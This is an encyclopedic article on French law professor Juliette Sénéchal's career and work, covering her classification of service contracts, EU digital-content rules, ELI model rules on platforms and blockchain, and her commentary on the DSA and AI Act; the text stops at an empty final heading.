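# Juliette Sénéchal: career and work in contract, consumer and European digital law

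## Training and posts at Lille, and the thesis on contracts for services

Juliette Sénéchal is a French professor of private law at the Université de Lille. She began as a specialist in the contract for services (*contrat d'entreprise*), in which one party works independently for another in return for payment. Repairs, medical care and custom-built furniture come under it. She later turned to consumer contracts, online platforms, blockchain and the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence, often in groups of scholars who advise European lawmakers or draft texts for them.

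### Career at Lille

Sénéchal took her doctorate in 2004 at Lille 2, which later merged into the Université de Lille. Grafiati's online bibliography *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Droit spécial des contrats'* lists her thesis as *Recherches sur le contrat d'entreprise et la classification des contrats spéciaux*, number 2004LIL20021, but names no supervisor or jury. Special contracts are named types of contract, such as sale, lease or agency, that have their own rules in addition to general contract law. The Aix-Marseille university press published the work in 2008 as *Le contrat d'entreprise au sein de la classification des contrats spéciaux*, with a preface by M. Defossez. Defossez may have supervised the thesis, since French supervisors often write such prefaces, but the preface alone does not prove it.

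In 2014, ten years after her doctorate, Sénéchal was still at Lille as a *maître de conférences*, a tenured university lecturer one rank below professor. She also held the HDR (*habilitation à diriger des recherches*), a qualification above the doctorate that entitles its holder to supervise doctoral research. She signed *Le contrat de services, un enjeu du mouvement européen de recodification* (2014) with both titles, and in that article she carried her thesis into the European debate. By October 2022 she was a professor; *30 Years of the Single Market* (Pichonnaz, Wendehorst and colleagues, 2022) gives her that title in the list of speakers for a webinar. The exact years in which she obtained the HDR and her chair remain uncertain, as do her teaching and her membership of any particular research centre at Lille.

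In 2014 she also described herself as a member of the European Law Institute (ELI) and Trans Europe Experts (TEE), both of which matter for the rest of her career. ELI, founded in 2011, is an independent non-profit body that drafts model rules and principles for European law. TEE is a French-based network of legal scholars that gives expert opinions on European law-making and divides its work by subject. The law professor Nathalie Sauphanor-Brouillaud co-directed its section on contracts, consumers and electronic commerce from 2015 to March 2017. Her *Curriculum vitae* (Sauphanor Brouillaud, 2025) lists a 2016 expert study that she coordinated with Sénéchal.

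The texts such groups comment on or draft differ in legal force. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, like a national statute. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write it into its own law. In February 2005, for example, France amended its consumer code to carry out a 1999 directive on consumer sales. Model rules are not binding, and scholars write them as a draft law for legislators to borrow from. In 2009, a group of scholars around Christian von Bar published the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for the whole of contract law that includes a part on services.

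### A contract with one article

The French Civil Code of 1804 has only one general provision on the contract for services. Article 1710 defines it, under the old name of *louage d'ouvrage* (hire of work), as a contract in which one party undertakes to do something for the other at an agreed price. The Code attaches no rules to that definition. Yet the legal author Alain Bénabent, whom Sénéchal quotes, called this contract the second pillar of the economy, beside sale.

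Sénéchal traced the trouble to the drafters' decision to classify the contract for services as a type of hire contract. In hire contracts, one person temporarily puts something at another's disposal, which a doctor or a builder does not do. The courts eventually removed the contract from that category but did not place it in another, leaving only the phrase "to do something" to describe it. She pointed out that the phrase has a double meaning. "Work" can mean the activity of working or the finished product, and article 1710 does not settle which the provider owes.

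Over the next two centuries, legislation narrowed the category. Transport and construction contracts are logically kinds of contract for services, but once they had rules of their own, lawyers treated them as separate contracts. The jurist André Tunc compared this process to an organism reproducing by splitting. The contract for services became whatever the other named contracts were not. Under the courts' working definition, a person does work for pay without being the client's subordinate, which would make it employment, and without representing the client, which would make it agency. After 1945, Parliament made contracts harder still to classify by creating hybrids, such as the contract to build an individual house, that fit none of the old types cleanly.

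While the category of contracts for services lost its clearest members, it also took in contracts that did not belong there. Article 1710 describes a simple exchange of one service for one price. But businesses developed long-term subcontracting and cooperation agreements, in which the parties decide on many of the services only as they go along. Some courts classed these as contracts for services because no other label was available. Unlike a simple exchange, these agreements need rules on who takes decisions during performance. Sénéchal concluded that the contract for services had become a catch-all and duplicated the unnamed contract (*contrat innommé*), the Code's category for agreements that match none of its named types.

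### Typology and classification

Her remedy in the thesis starts from a distinction between two ways of ordering legal categories, typology and classification. A typology defines each type separately, as a dictionary defines words, so types can overlap and leave gaps. A classification divides a genus into species by a stated difference, so the species exclude one another and together cover the whole genus. On her reading, the drafters of 1804 mixed the two methods, and the courts turned the contract for services from a badly placed species into a mere type when they removed it from the hire family.

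The choice between a typology and a classification has practical effects. If a cabinetmaker agrees to build a bookcase and hand it over for a price, the contract looks like both a sale of a future object and a contract for services. A typology defines both but gives no principle for choosing between them, whereas a classification has to supply one. A classification also fills gaps in the rules, because each species of contract takes on the rules of its genus.

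Sénéchal classified contracts by the purpose the parties pursue (*finalité*). She looked first at the structure of that purpose, meaning how the parties' contributions relate to each other, and then at its elements, such as what one party supplies and when. Each division yields two opposites and a hybrid between them. A division near the top of the classification separates the exchange contract, in which the parties swap goods or services, from the organisation contract, in which they pool them, as in a company. The hybrid, which she called the *contrat-souche*, sets up a lasting framework for a series of exchanges. Her examples are employment and distribution contracts. She would also move the many long-term business agreements that had been classed as contracts for services into this category.

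Further divisions narrow the classification to exchange contracts, and then to those in which one party supplies something once and for good. She divided these into immediate sale, deferred sale and the contract for services. She rejected more familiar distinctions at this level, including the one between things, rights and activities. She also kept the unnamed contract as a category for unforeseen arrangements, since a closed system would soon have gone out of date.

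In this scheme, specific work distinguishes the contract for services from a sale. French courts already used that test, but only where the provider supplied a physical object. Sénéchal extended it to services of every kind. If the provider designs the performance around the client's particular need, as when a cabinetmaker designs a bookcase for an awkward alcove, the contract is one for services, and delivery necessarily comes later. If the provider has fixed the characteristics in advance and only delivery comes later, as with a bookcase built to order from a catalogue, it is a deferred sale. If the thing already exists and changes hands at once, it is an immediate sale.

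Under the scheme, standardised services also become objects of sale. This is unusual because French law treats every service, however uniform, as the subject of a contract for services. Sénéchal could cite René Savatier, who had written about the "sale of services" in the early 1970s, and a 1990 EU directive that uses the vocabulary of sale for package holidays. But the scheme reduces the transfer of ownership, which most lawyers regard as central to a sale, to a secondary effect that may or may not occur.

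### Means, results and the Common European Sales Law

The 2014 article grew out of a talk for a Polish research project on European standards for the quality of services. It applies this analysis to a pending proposal, the Common European Sales Law (CESL). The European Commission had proposed this regulation in October 2011 as a set of rules that the parties to a contract could choose in place of national law. It was to cover sales, the supply of digital content and "related services" such as installation or maintenance. In February 2014 the European Parliament backed the proposal with substantial amendments.

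Article 148 of the proposal required the provider to achieve any specific result promised in the contract, expressly or by implication. Otherwise, the provider had only to work with the care and skill of a reasonable professional. A French lawyer would recognise these as the duty of result and the duty of means, which the jurist René Demogue had introduced into French law and the brothers Henri and Léon Mazeaud had reworked.

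French courts first applied the distinction in cases about services. In 1911 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that a carrier had a duty to achieve a result, the safety of its passengers. In 1936 it held that a doctor had a contract with the patient and promised conscientious care but not a cure. Sénéchal observed that for other special contracts, the court picked one of the two duties and applied it to the whole category. It never did this for contracts for services, and so it created two kinds of contract under one name.

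She accepted that the split matches the double meaning of "work" as activity and product, but objected that the courts had drawn the line badly and developed almost no rules for either category. They had also distinguished services that concern a physical object from those that do not, and the two divisions do not coincide. Even the rules for physical objects, which are better developed, do not settle how and when the client becomes owner of the finished thing. The CESL thus drew, for all of Europe, on French rules that she had just described as having many gaps.

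In a footnote, she quotes another criticism of article 148, from a 2012 commentary by Zoll and Watson. They objected to the default presumption of a mere duty of care, because most of the related services within the scope of the CESL are typical promises of a result. A legislator could meet their objection by reversing the presumption, but Sénéchal's would require a new definition of the contract itself.

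### Her alternative

She proposed dividing contracts for services into three categories, according to how likely the provider is to achieve the result the client wants. That likelihood depends largely on who controls the steps leading to the result.

| Contract | Control of the process | What the provider owes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrat d'activité* | The result is too uncertain to promise | A strengthened duty of means | Medical care, teaching, finding a business partner for a client |
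| *Contrat d'œuvre* | The provider supplies and controls every step | A duty of result | Furniture for which the client imposes neither material nor design; a specific building on the provider's own land |
| *Contrat d'ouvrage* | The client imposes the material or the design | A duty of result, except where the imposed element fails | Furniture from the client's wood; a specific building on the client's land |

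Her scheme keeps the duties of means and result, but they follow from the contract's place in the classification, so a judge would no longer have to assign them case by case. Under the *contrat d'ouvrage*, a cabinetmaker who receives warped timber from the client can still be responsible for the joinery without being responsible for the wood, a situation that a simple two-way split treats crudely.

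The article then sets out rules for the life of the contract. The performance does not yet exist when the parties first agree, so they may leave its details and price open. The provider must do work that fits the client's need and meets the current standards of the trade. On delivery, the client inspects the work and may refuse it, accept it, or accept it with reservations. The parties must agree a price at this point if they have not already done so. Acceptance ends the provider's duty to match the client's need, except for defects covered by the client's reservations. From then on, the provider guarantees that the work will meet the standards of the trade for its reasonable lifetime.

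Sénéchal called this guarantee an *obligation d'épreuve* and distinguished it from the seller's warranty against hidden defects. The obligation also covers visible faults, even those the client failed to mention at acceptance. She reasoned that a person who charges for work promises competence, and should not escape that promise because the client overlooked a fault.

A *contrat d'activité* requires an additional round of consent. A surgeon who takes on a patient would first owe a diagnosis. The surgeon would then have to withdraw if the task was beyond them, which Sénéchal called a duty of modesty, or otherwise warn the patient of the risks. The duty to treat would arise only if the patient agreed again after the warning. After the treatment, the patient would expressly accept the price.

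The plan is more coherent than the law it would replace, but its central test has a weakness, because work can be more or less specific. A kitchen assembled from standard units to fit one room falls between a catalogue product and a commissioned one, and much would depend on how a court classified it. Sénéchal also noted that European law was moving away from the test. The French consumer rules of 2005 treat contracts for goods still to be manufactured as sales for the purposes of the guarantee of conformity. The CESL did the same for its whole law of sale, however much labour the goods required. Under her scheme, legislators would have had to generalise a criterion that they had just abandoned for consumers.

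### What became of the two reforms

The CESL never became law. The Commission announced in December 2014 that it would replace the proposal, and in 2019 the EU adopted two narrower directives, one on digital content and digital services and one on the sale of goods. Sénéchal had imagined that a second optional instrument, with complete rules on service contracts, might follow the CESL. None did, and the directive on digital content does not cover non-digital services.

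In France the government first rewrote general contract law, by an ordinance of February 2016 that Parliament ratified in April 2018. The new article 1165 of the Civil Code (reproduced in *Les contrats spéciaux*, Alleaume and Abd El Hafiz's course materials for 2025–26) allows the parties to a service contract to begin without a price. The provider may then set it, but must justify the amount if the client disputes it, and a judge can award damages or end the contract if the provider abuses this power. Sénéchal had also wanted to let the parties settle the price later, but her rules would have required the client to agree to it after delivery, rather than letting the provider set it alone.

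According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation de l'avant-projet de réforme du droit des contrats spéciaux*, a commission of eight then prepared a preliminary draft reform of special contracts, following a mission letter of April 2020. Six of its members were academics, four of whom had written a reference work on the subject. ICP's *Retour sur le colloque consacré à « l'avant-projet de réforme du droit des contrats spéciaux »* describes the aim as bringing the rules on special contracts into line with the new general law. This is more modest than reclassifying the contracts by purpose, but the reform does cover special contracts as a whole, as Sénéchal had urged.

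The work has been slow. Olivier Deshayes, a law professor who edited a 2012 volume on the CESL in TEE's book series, has led the project at the ministry since 2024, according to Deshayes (2025). On 11 February 2026 the ministry's director of civil affairs closed a conference at the Cour de cassation on ten years of the contract reform. Her department's newsletter, DACS (2026), described the reform of special contracts as still under way.

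## Expert advice and group drafting on digital contracts, platforms and blockchain, 2015 to 2023

After the CESL failed, the EU had no rules for products that are partly things and partly services, a problem close to the subject of Sénéchal's thesis. On 9 December 2015 the European Commission proposed a directive on contracts for the supply of digital content, COM(2015) 634. Its broad definition of "digital content" covered music files and software as well as cloud storage and social networks. Sénéchal published an article that year in the *Revue de l'Union européenne* whose title asks whether digital content is one notion or two.

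Between 2016 and 2023 she worked on digital law in four groups. Each group's members wrote or approved its texts together, so the rules described below can't be treated as her personal views.

### Digital content: advice to a French ministry

Sénéchal and Natacha Sauphanor-Brouillaud coordinated the 2016 expert study by TEE and INRIA, the French public research institute for computer science. An office of the DGCCRF, the consumer and competition authority in the French economics ministry, commissioned the study for negotiations on the proposal in the Council, where member state governments amend and vote on EU laws. Sauphanor-Brouillaud records that the journal *Contrats Concurrence Consommation* published the results in six parts in February 2017 and that she presented them at TEE's annual forum that March.

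The third part, *Contenu numérique* (Pucheral, Anciaux and colleagues, 2017), covers the definition. Sénéchal is one of its twelve authors and is listed with Sauphanor-Brouillaud as co-director of TEE's contracts section.

The computer scientists first pointed out that the proposal treated data from the supplier, such as a film, as content, and mentioned services only for data that consumers or other users provide. A music service such as iTunes fits neither description, because the supplier provides both the songs and the remote access to them. They therefore distinguished local from remote use. Someone who buys a film on DVD no longer needs the supplier to watch it, while someone who streams it does, and the supplier can also see every use.

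The lawyers objected that the Commission had confused a service with its object, since data can be the object of a service but is not itself a service. The label also had consequences outside contract law, such as in tax, where France charged 5.5% on the sale of a book, printed or digital, and 20% on a service. The group proposed defining digital content and the related digital services separately and putting both in the directive's title. Sénéchal had drawn the line differently in her thesis, where a standardised service could itself be an object of sale.

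A second problem concerned software embedded in goods. The proposal covered a DVD, which only carries content, but excluded the software in a washing machine. A program that came with a phone would therefore follow the rules on goods, with a two-year guarantee, while an app the owner installed later would have a guarantee with no time limit. The problem was worse for internet-connected objects, because the proposal left liability for them to a law that the Commission had not yet published.

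Pucheral and colleagues recommended including embedded software and connected objects in the directive. If a fault clearly came from the hardware, the law on goods would apply. If the trader could not prove where the fault came from, the digital content rules would apply, because they were then more favourable to consumers. The group said this advice might change depending on the final texts. It also wanted the directive to cover internet calls and messages, such as those on Skype and WhatsApp, which otherwise risked being covered by neither of two sets of rules.

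Directive 2019/770, which the EU adopted in May 2019, distinguishes digital content from digital services. Digital content is data produced and supplied in digital form. A digital service allows the user to create, process, store or access such data, or to share and interact with data that users upload. The word "access" can cover the iTunes case. The directive applies largely the same rules to both, so the distinction the lawyers had asked for has little effect on what a consumer can claim. The supplier must provide what the contract specifies and what a consumer can reasonably expect, including updates. If the product falls short, the consumer can have it corrected, pay less or, in more serious cases, end the contract.

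The directive also covers internet messaging, as the group had wished, but the EU rejected the group's solution for embedded software. Software that comes with goods under the contract of sale falls under the companion directive on the sale of goods, 2019/771, and in case of doubt the law presumes that the sale includes it. The buyer of a faulty smart watch therefore does not need to know whether the hardware or the software failed. The group had sought the same result through its rule on proof. These points of agreement do not prove that the study had influence, because how far the French government used it in the Council is not documented.

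The European Commission and Parliament are not known to have commissioned any study from Sénéchal. Sauphanor Brouillaud lists two contracts from 2015, one for a Commission study of the mandatory rules on distance sales and the other a framework contract for expert advice to the Parliament's legal affairs committee, but neither entry mentions Sénéchal. The EU's Justice Programme co-funded the publication of the two ELI texts she worked on next, but ELI had started both projects itself.

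### Model rules for online platforms

The European Law Institute's (ELI) *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019) lists five reporters, who led the discussions and formulated the results, and fourteen other team members, including Sénéchal. The rules grew out of a draft directive that a separate research group wrote in 2015 and 2016. ELI's council took over the project in 2016, and work ran from January 2017 to December 2019. Sénéchal attended at least three of the six project meetings, in Krakow, Osnabrück and Aalborg. In 2018 she and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon edited a book on the role and liability of platform operators, in which the reporter Fryderyk Zoll discussed the earlier draft. ELI's members adopted the 28 articles in March 2020, according to slides by another reporter, Busch (2026), *The ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms*.

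A purchase through a platform involves three contracts. The customer and the supplier each have one with the platform for the use of its service. The third, between the supplier and the customer, is for the goods, services or digital content. If a holiday flat has no heating, the guest's claim under ordinary contract law is against the host, because the platform did not promise to provide the flat. The guest may not have understood this, and the host may be hard to find or unable to pay.

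To address the misunderstanding, article 13 requires the platform to tell the customer prominently that the contract will be with a supplier and not with the platform, both at the earliest opportunity and directly before the customer commits. If the platform fails to do so, article 19 allows the customer to use against it every right and remedy available against the supplier, although the platform does not become a party to their contract.

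The drafters took this idea partly from *Wathelet*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A garage had sold a used car without properly telling the buyer that it was acting for a private owner, and the court held that consumer law could treat the garage as the seller.

Even after disclosure, the platform is liable under article 20 if the customer has reasonable grounds to rely on its "predominant influence" over the supplier. The article lists seven indicative criteria for a court to weigh, and no fixed number of them decides the case.

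Suppose a booking platform offers rooms in private homes. It sets the nightly price, takes every payment and passes it to the host the day after the guest arrives. Each page carries a clear notice that the guest's contract is with the host.

| Criterion in article 20 | The booking platform |
|---|---|
| Supplier and customer can conclude the contract only through the platform | Met: guests book and pay on the site |
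| The platform withholds the supplier's identity or contact details until the contract exists | Not met: each listing gives the host's name and telephone number |
| All payments go through systems that allow the platform to withhold the supplier's money | Met: it holds the money until after arrival |
| The platform essentially determines the terms of the contract | Not met: hosts write their own house rules and cancellation terms |
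| The platform sets the price | Met |
| The marketing focuses on the platform rather than the suppliers | Met: advertisements show only the platform's brand |
| The platform promises to monitor suppliers and enforce standards beyond what the law requires | Not met |

The notice satisfies article 13, so article 19 does not apply. But a court would probably hold the platform liable under article 20, because it controls the price and the payments and sells the rooms under its own name. The guest in the unheated flat could then claim a price reduction from the platform as well as from the host. Under article 21, a consumer can rely on consumer law against the platform even when the host is a private individual to whom that law does not apply. The platform can recover its loss from the host under article 25. The guest's case would be much weaker if hosts set their own prices and received the money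 at once.

The test depends on what the customer can reasonably rely on, but a guest may have no way of knowing who set the price or who can withhold the payment. The second criterion is also hard to reconcile with article 14. That article lets a platform keep the supplier's identity confidential until the contract is concluded, because the platform may have a legitimate interest in protecting its business, but a platform that does so strengthens the case for its own liability.

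The DSA is narrower. It removes a platform's exemption from consumer-law liability when an average consumer could believe that the platform, or someone under its control, is the supplier, but any claim against the platform must rest on other law.

So far, the model rules have been used mainly as a reference text. The European Law Institute's project page for the rules lists a Japanese translation. On 13 February 2026, Christoph Busch presented them in New York at a colloquium of UNCITRAL, the UN body that works to harmonise trade law. In his slides, he stressed that the liability rules give customers additional rights without interfering with general contract law. UNCITRAL's provisional programme, *Colloquium on harmonizing law in the age of digital trade and finance* (2026), describes the work on platforms as exploratory, so the presentation did not commit UNCITRAL to the rules. Sénéchal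 is not among the listed speakers.

### A cooling-off period written in code

Sénéchal had a larger role at the start of ELI's next project, its principles on blockchain and smart contracts. She was one of three reporters, with Martin Hanzl and Sjef van Erp, who also chaired the team. Work began in September 2018, and she was a reporter until January 2021. ELI's council approved the text in July 2022, and its members approved it that September. The final version, the European Law Institute's *ELI Principles on Blockchain Technology, Smart Contracts and Consumer Protection* (2023), gives no reason for her departure, and her share in the final wording is unknown.

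A blockchain is a shared record in which many computers store transactions in linked blocks. Users can add blocks but cannot normally change old ones. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction automatically when set conditions are met. The team first studied practical uses, but examples soon went out of date as the technology changed, so the reporters turned to general legal questions. According to the European Law Institute's project page, the European Commission suggested that the principles also cover consumers, and six of the eighteen do.

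Principle 17 concerns the cooling-off period, the 14 days that EU law usually gives consumers to withdraw from an online contract without giving a reason. In an ordinary purchase, the customer writes to the seller, who refunds the money. A smart contract may already have paid the seller, the program has no instruction to return the money, and no one can simply delete the payment from the blockchain. The consumer still has a right to withdraw but may have to pursue the seller, perhaps an unknown one abroad, for a refund.

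The principle therefore requires the business to build the right into the program. How it does so depends on what "cooling-off" means in the particular contract:

- With a period of reflection, the consumer has an offer to consider and no binding contract yet. The program must not start until the consumer accepts.
- With a right of withdrawal, the contract already binds the consumer. Using the right must itself trigger a reverse transaction, which is a new payment or transfer in the opposite direction. The old record stays in place, but its economic effect disappears.

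The program must also tell consumers about the right to withdraw and confirm when a reverse transaction has taken place. It needs no such function if the consumer would not have this right in an ordinary contract, as with digital content that the supplier has begun to deliver after the consumer agreed to this and acknowledged losing the right.

Automatic reversal works best when both the payment and the purchased item exist on the blockchain. If a consumer buys a digital token, the program can return the money and take back the token together. With a physical item such as a bicycle, it can only return the money. For such cases, the European Law Institute provides for a later reversal or a claim to the value in money, and suggests that a third party could hold the payment in the meantime. This would protect both parties but sacrifice some of the speed that makes smart contracts attractive.

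The drafters rejected the slogan "code is law". They reasoned that if programmers cannot build a consumer's right into the software, the consumer should not bear the consequences. The legal force of the duty is uncertain. The explanatory notes to principle 17 say that the principle "introduces" it, but principle 1 states that the principles are not intended to amend or create law. A court could use the duty to interpret existing consumer law but could not enforce it based on the ELI text alone. The principles are available in Spanish and Turkish translations, and ELI hopes they will help legislators and judges.

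### Electronic commerce in the draft European Business Code

The fourth group wrote the book on electronic commerce for a draft European Business Code, a project of the Association Henri Capitant, an association of lawyers based in France. Sénéchal, a professor at Lille, was one of the group's seven members. Among the other members, Busch, Alberto De Franceschi and Célia Zolynski had been on the ELI platform team with her, and Nathalie Martial-Braz and Zolynski had contributed to the study for the DGCCRF. The group delivered its text in September 2023.

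In *Projet de Code européen des affaires*, Arroyo, Busch and colleagues argue that EU law on electronic commerce has too many rules, some technically out of date and others contradictory, especially in their definitions. One company can be a hosting service, an online platform, an intermediation service and a gatekeeper, each under a different law with its own duties. The group wanted legislators to overhaul these categories but kept most of them in its own draft because the duties depend on them. It also left most of the substantive rules unchanged because governments and Parliament had only recently negotiated them, so the draft reorganises the law more than it simplifies it.

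The main innovation is to extend the rules of Directive 2019/770 to contracts between businesses. A small firm whose accounting software fails could demand a working version, a lower price or an end to the contract, as a consumer can. Arroyo and colleagues justify this by pointing to the unequal bargaining power common between businesses in digital trade. But the parties may agree otherwise, so a powerful software company could use its standard terms to exclude much of this protection. The draft also shows signs of haste. Its article on updates still refers in places to "the consumer", although the code applies only between businesses.

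Another rule closely follows the ELI liability test. A business that can reasonably rely on a platform's decisive influence over a transaction may use its contractual remedies against the platform, which can then recover its loss from the supplier. A court would look at the platform's influence over payment, communication, prices, default terms and the presentation of products. A small company that had booked the unheated flat for an employee could bring the same claim as the guest in the earlier example.

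The group argued at length about whether to go further on liability, but stayed close to existing law to make the draft politically acceptable. In a note to the article it took from the DSA, it said that this article could make the rule on decisive influence unnecessary. That is doubtful, because the DSA article only removes an exemption, while the group's rule gives the customer a claim.

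## Her own writing on platforms, blockchains and AI regulation, 2022 to 2026

Sénéchal's paper for the ELI webinar of 6 October 2022 is her work alone, unlike the platform and blockchain rules she had helped ELI draft. Pichonnaz and colleagues published it with papers by four other speakers, under a notice that no ELI body had approved the texts. The paper is about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique entries on a blockchain that people buy and sell, often linked to a digital picture. An NFT of a work by the artist Beeple had sold for $69 million.

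### Who controls an NFT

The paper begins with a history of swings between decentralisation and centralisation. The early web was decentralised, and people navigated it with browsers and links. It soon held more information than anyone could sort through, so attention became scarce, and large platforms grew by using personal data to choose what each person saw. Sénéchal warned that such targeting may influence a customer's consent to a contract. The economist Jean Tirole had described platforms as interfaces between groups such as buyers, sellers and advertisers, and as guardians that regulate the market and themselves. She called this vision "reassuring" and noted that the EU was about to regulate the dominant platforms as gatekeepers.

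Blockchains decentralised the technology, but a few large networks still held much of the economic power. Platform companies then tried to use blockchains themselves. One consortium planned its own ledger for payments, which Sénéchal believed it had abandoned in January 2022. Her description fits Diem, the currency project led by Facebook.

Platforms also used blockchains to sell exclusivity, through NFTs. An NFT doesn't stop anyone from copying a picture on the internet. Storing a whole picture on a blockchain would cost too much, so the token usually contains only the picture's web address, sometimes with a digital fingerprint of the file. Sénéchal asked whether the buyer gets a property right, a claim against a person, a piece of evidence or just a line of code. She also listed what the law might call the buyer, including a consumer, a speculator or a "victim".

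As in her thesis, she looked for the structure of the exchange before choosing a label. She found that an NFT marketplace has two roles, each with its own contracts:

- As issuer, it creates the token under a contract with the creator, who may hold rights in a picture or other item.
- As intermediary, it brings together a seller and a buyer, and may do so again at every resale. They trade the token together with a reference, or a right, to something else. This may already exist, like a picture, or lie in the future, like a chat with a celebrity.

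The company that creates the NFT is thus also its regular broker. Sénéchal drew on the mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye, who describes the issuer as a trusted third party and concludes that an NFT is never fully decentralised. But she went too far in treating a central platform as necessary for every NFT. An artist can write a smart contract and issue tokens without a marketplace, and holders can transfer them directly. Her account fits tokens that a marketplace issues with its own tools.

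The classification can affect whether a buyer has a remedy when something goes wrong. For example, a consumer might pay a professional seller for a token linked to a picture, and the page with the picture might then disappear. The buyer may be entitled to a remedy under the rules on digital content if the seller promised access to the picture, but may have no claim if the seller promised only the token, which still works. Sénéchal did not choose a classification, but she expected consumer law to gain influence whichever one prevailed.

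She argued that new EU laws on digital services and digital assets left these questions open. Negotiators had agreed in June 2022 to exclude NFTs from MiCA, the EU regulation on crypto-assets, unless they fell within its existing categories. The final regulation, adopted in 2023, excludes crypto-assets that are unique and not interchangeable. Under its preamble, a large series of tokens may count as interchangeable even if each has its own number. The regulation therefore leaves a wider gap for a single artwork than for a series of thousands of similar avatars.

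She also thought NFTs might be worth more in a metaverse, a lasting virtual world, where a blockchain could serve as a land register. The metaverse's operator could refuse to display a picture for anyone except the token holder, which no seller can do on the open internet. Drawing on the Italian jurist Santi Romano, she suggested that a metaverse and a blockchain could together form a legal order that competes with the state's. The paper ends with the analysis of the contracts and makes no recommendations to lawmakers.

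### Artificial intelligence in the Digital Services Act

Her next sole-authored text is a 26-page chapter, *AI regulation in the Digital Services Act and consumer protection* (2023), subtitled "from DSA I to DSA II". It appeared in a book on AI governance and consumer protection edited by Marion Ho-Dac, Cécile Pellegrini and Axel Voss. The French open archive HAL lists the chapter without a file or an abstract, and her argument can't be reconstructed from the title alone. The EU has adopted only one Digital Services Act, so "DSA I" and "DSA II" are not official names, and the archive entry does not explain them.

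Platforms use machine learning to rank posts, choose advertisements and remove content. The DSA regulates these activities whatever the technique used, so a platform cannot escape its duties by arguing that its software is not AI.

| DSA article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| 26 | Online platforms | Label advertisements, say who paid and explain the targeting; never target by profiling with sensitive data such as health or religion |
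| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main criteria of recommender systems and any options for changing them |
| 28 | Online platforms | Protect minors who use the service, and show them no advertisements based on profiling |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them |
| 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
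| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer a version of each recommender system without profiling |
| 39 | Very large platforms and search engines | Keep a public archive of advertisements |

A recommender system determines what a user sees and in what order. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests. A platform is "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has then formally designated it as such. Micro and small companies are exempt from articles 25 to 28 unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

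A company whose video app has 60 million users in the EU and ranks clips by each user's predicted viewing time must explain this criterion in its terms and offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. It must also examine whether the ranking spreads illegal content or harms fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or users' mental well-being. If the ranking keeps teenagers awake, the company may have to change it, even if every clip is lawful.

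The Commission has begun to use these powers. A speaker in a conference transcript from the French child protection association e-Enfance (2026) reports that the Commission found TikTok's algorithm posed specific systemic risks and was, at that stage, incompatible with the DSA. Possible remedies included warning messages, a black-and-white mode and fewer notifications. The speaker acknowledged that this first step had taken nearly three years.

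The system depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska, whose paper precedes Sénéchal's in the 2022 ELI collection, warned that involving very large platforms in assessing their own impact would strengthen them as private lawmakers. The first risk reports gave her worry some support. *Les rapports sur les risques systémiques* (2025), a set of Cnam slides presented at a Paris workshop in October 2025, criticised the reports for their redactions, self-promotion and lack of a standard method. The slides noted little self-criticism about risks from the services themselves, but welcomed better layout and the use of risk matrices. Outside audits and the Commission's powers only partly offset this reliance on companies, because both begin largely from the company's own account.

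### The AI Act as a three-headed hydra

On 11 March 2024, two days before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, Sénéchal published an article on it in the legal news service *Dalloz actualité*. In the title, she calls the "final – provisional" text "une hydre à trois têtes" (a three-headed hydra), without identifying the heads. Ho-Dac (2024) cites the article in a footnote to *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, without describing or answering its argument.

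Guessing which three-part division Sénéchal meant would be risky, because Ho-Dac makes two and Sénéchal may have meant either or another one. Ho-Dac divides the Act's rules into requirements for AI systems and models, enforcement by public authorities, and support for innovation. She also divides the AI that the Act regulates into prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

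Ho-Dac's analysis can still be used to test whether the Act is as many-sided as the image implies. The Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes. It bans eight practices, including certain forms of manipulation and social scoring, but many of the bans have conditions or exceptions. Governments secured a broad exception that lets law enforcement use some biometric systems. Ho-Dac thinks these conditions and exceptions make the bans hard to predict, especially since providers must first judge for themselves whether a ban applies.

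Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already require an outside body to check. The others are for 25 listed uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and migration. A provider can take a system out of this second group by finding that it poses no significant risk, and Ho-Dac asks whether the law should have left providers so much freedom. The Act limits that freedom by requiring the provider to document the finding and by always treating a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

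Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, late in the negotiations. All providers of such models have some duties, and stricter ones apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the provider may contest this. Ho-Dac finds the rules outside the high-risk category so fragmentary that they seem to leave a regulatory gap.

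Recommender systems show how the AI Act and the DSA fit together. In June 2023 Parliament wanted to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act does not list them. The video app's ranking therefore falls mainly under the DSA, unless it manipulates people badly enough to fall under one of the AI Act's bans. If the app also includes a general-purpose model, then according to the AI Act's preamble, complying with the DSA's risk rules is presumed to satisfy the corresponding AI Act duties, unless a significant new risk appears.

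The parts of the Act also began to apply at different times. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces from August 2026, have applied since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. In June 2026 Parliament approved the resulting amendment, the AI omnibus, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Szczepanski, *AI Omnibus*, 2026). French Socialists and members of the liberal Renew group largely abstained. Lawmakers say in the amendment's preamble (Council of the EU, 2026) that experience with the parts of the Act that already apply can inform the rest.

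In December 2026, a company that trains a large model already has duties under the Act, while the main requirements for a tool that screens job applicants do not yet apply. The delay has made the Act more uneven in practice than the text Sénéchal described in March 2024, but it neither confirms nor refutes her specific criticism.

### Manipulation and the proposal for a neuro-ethical law

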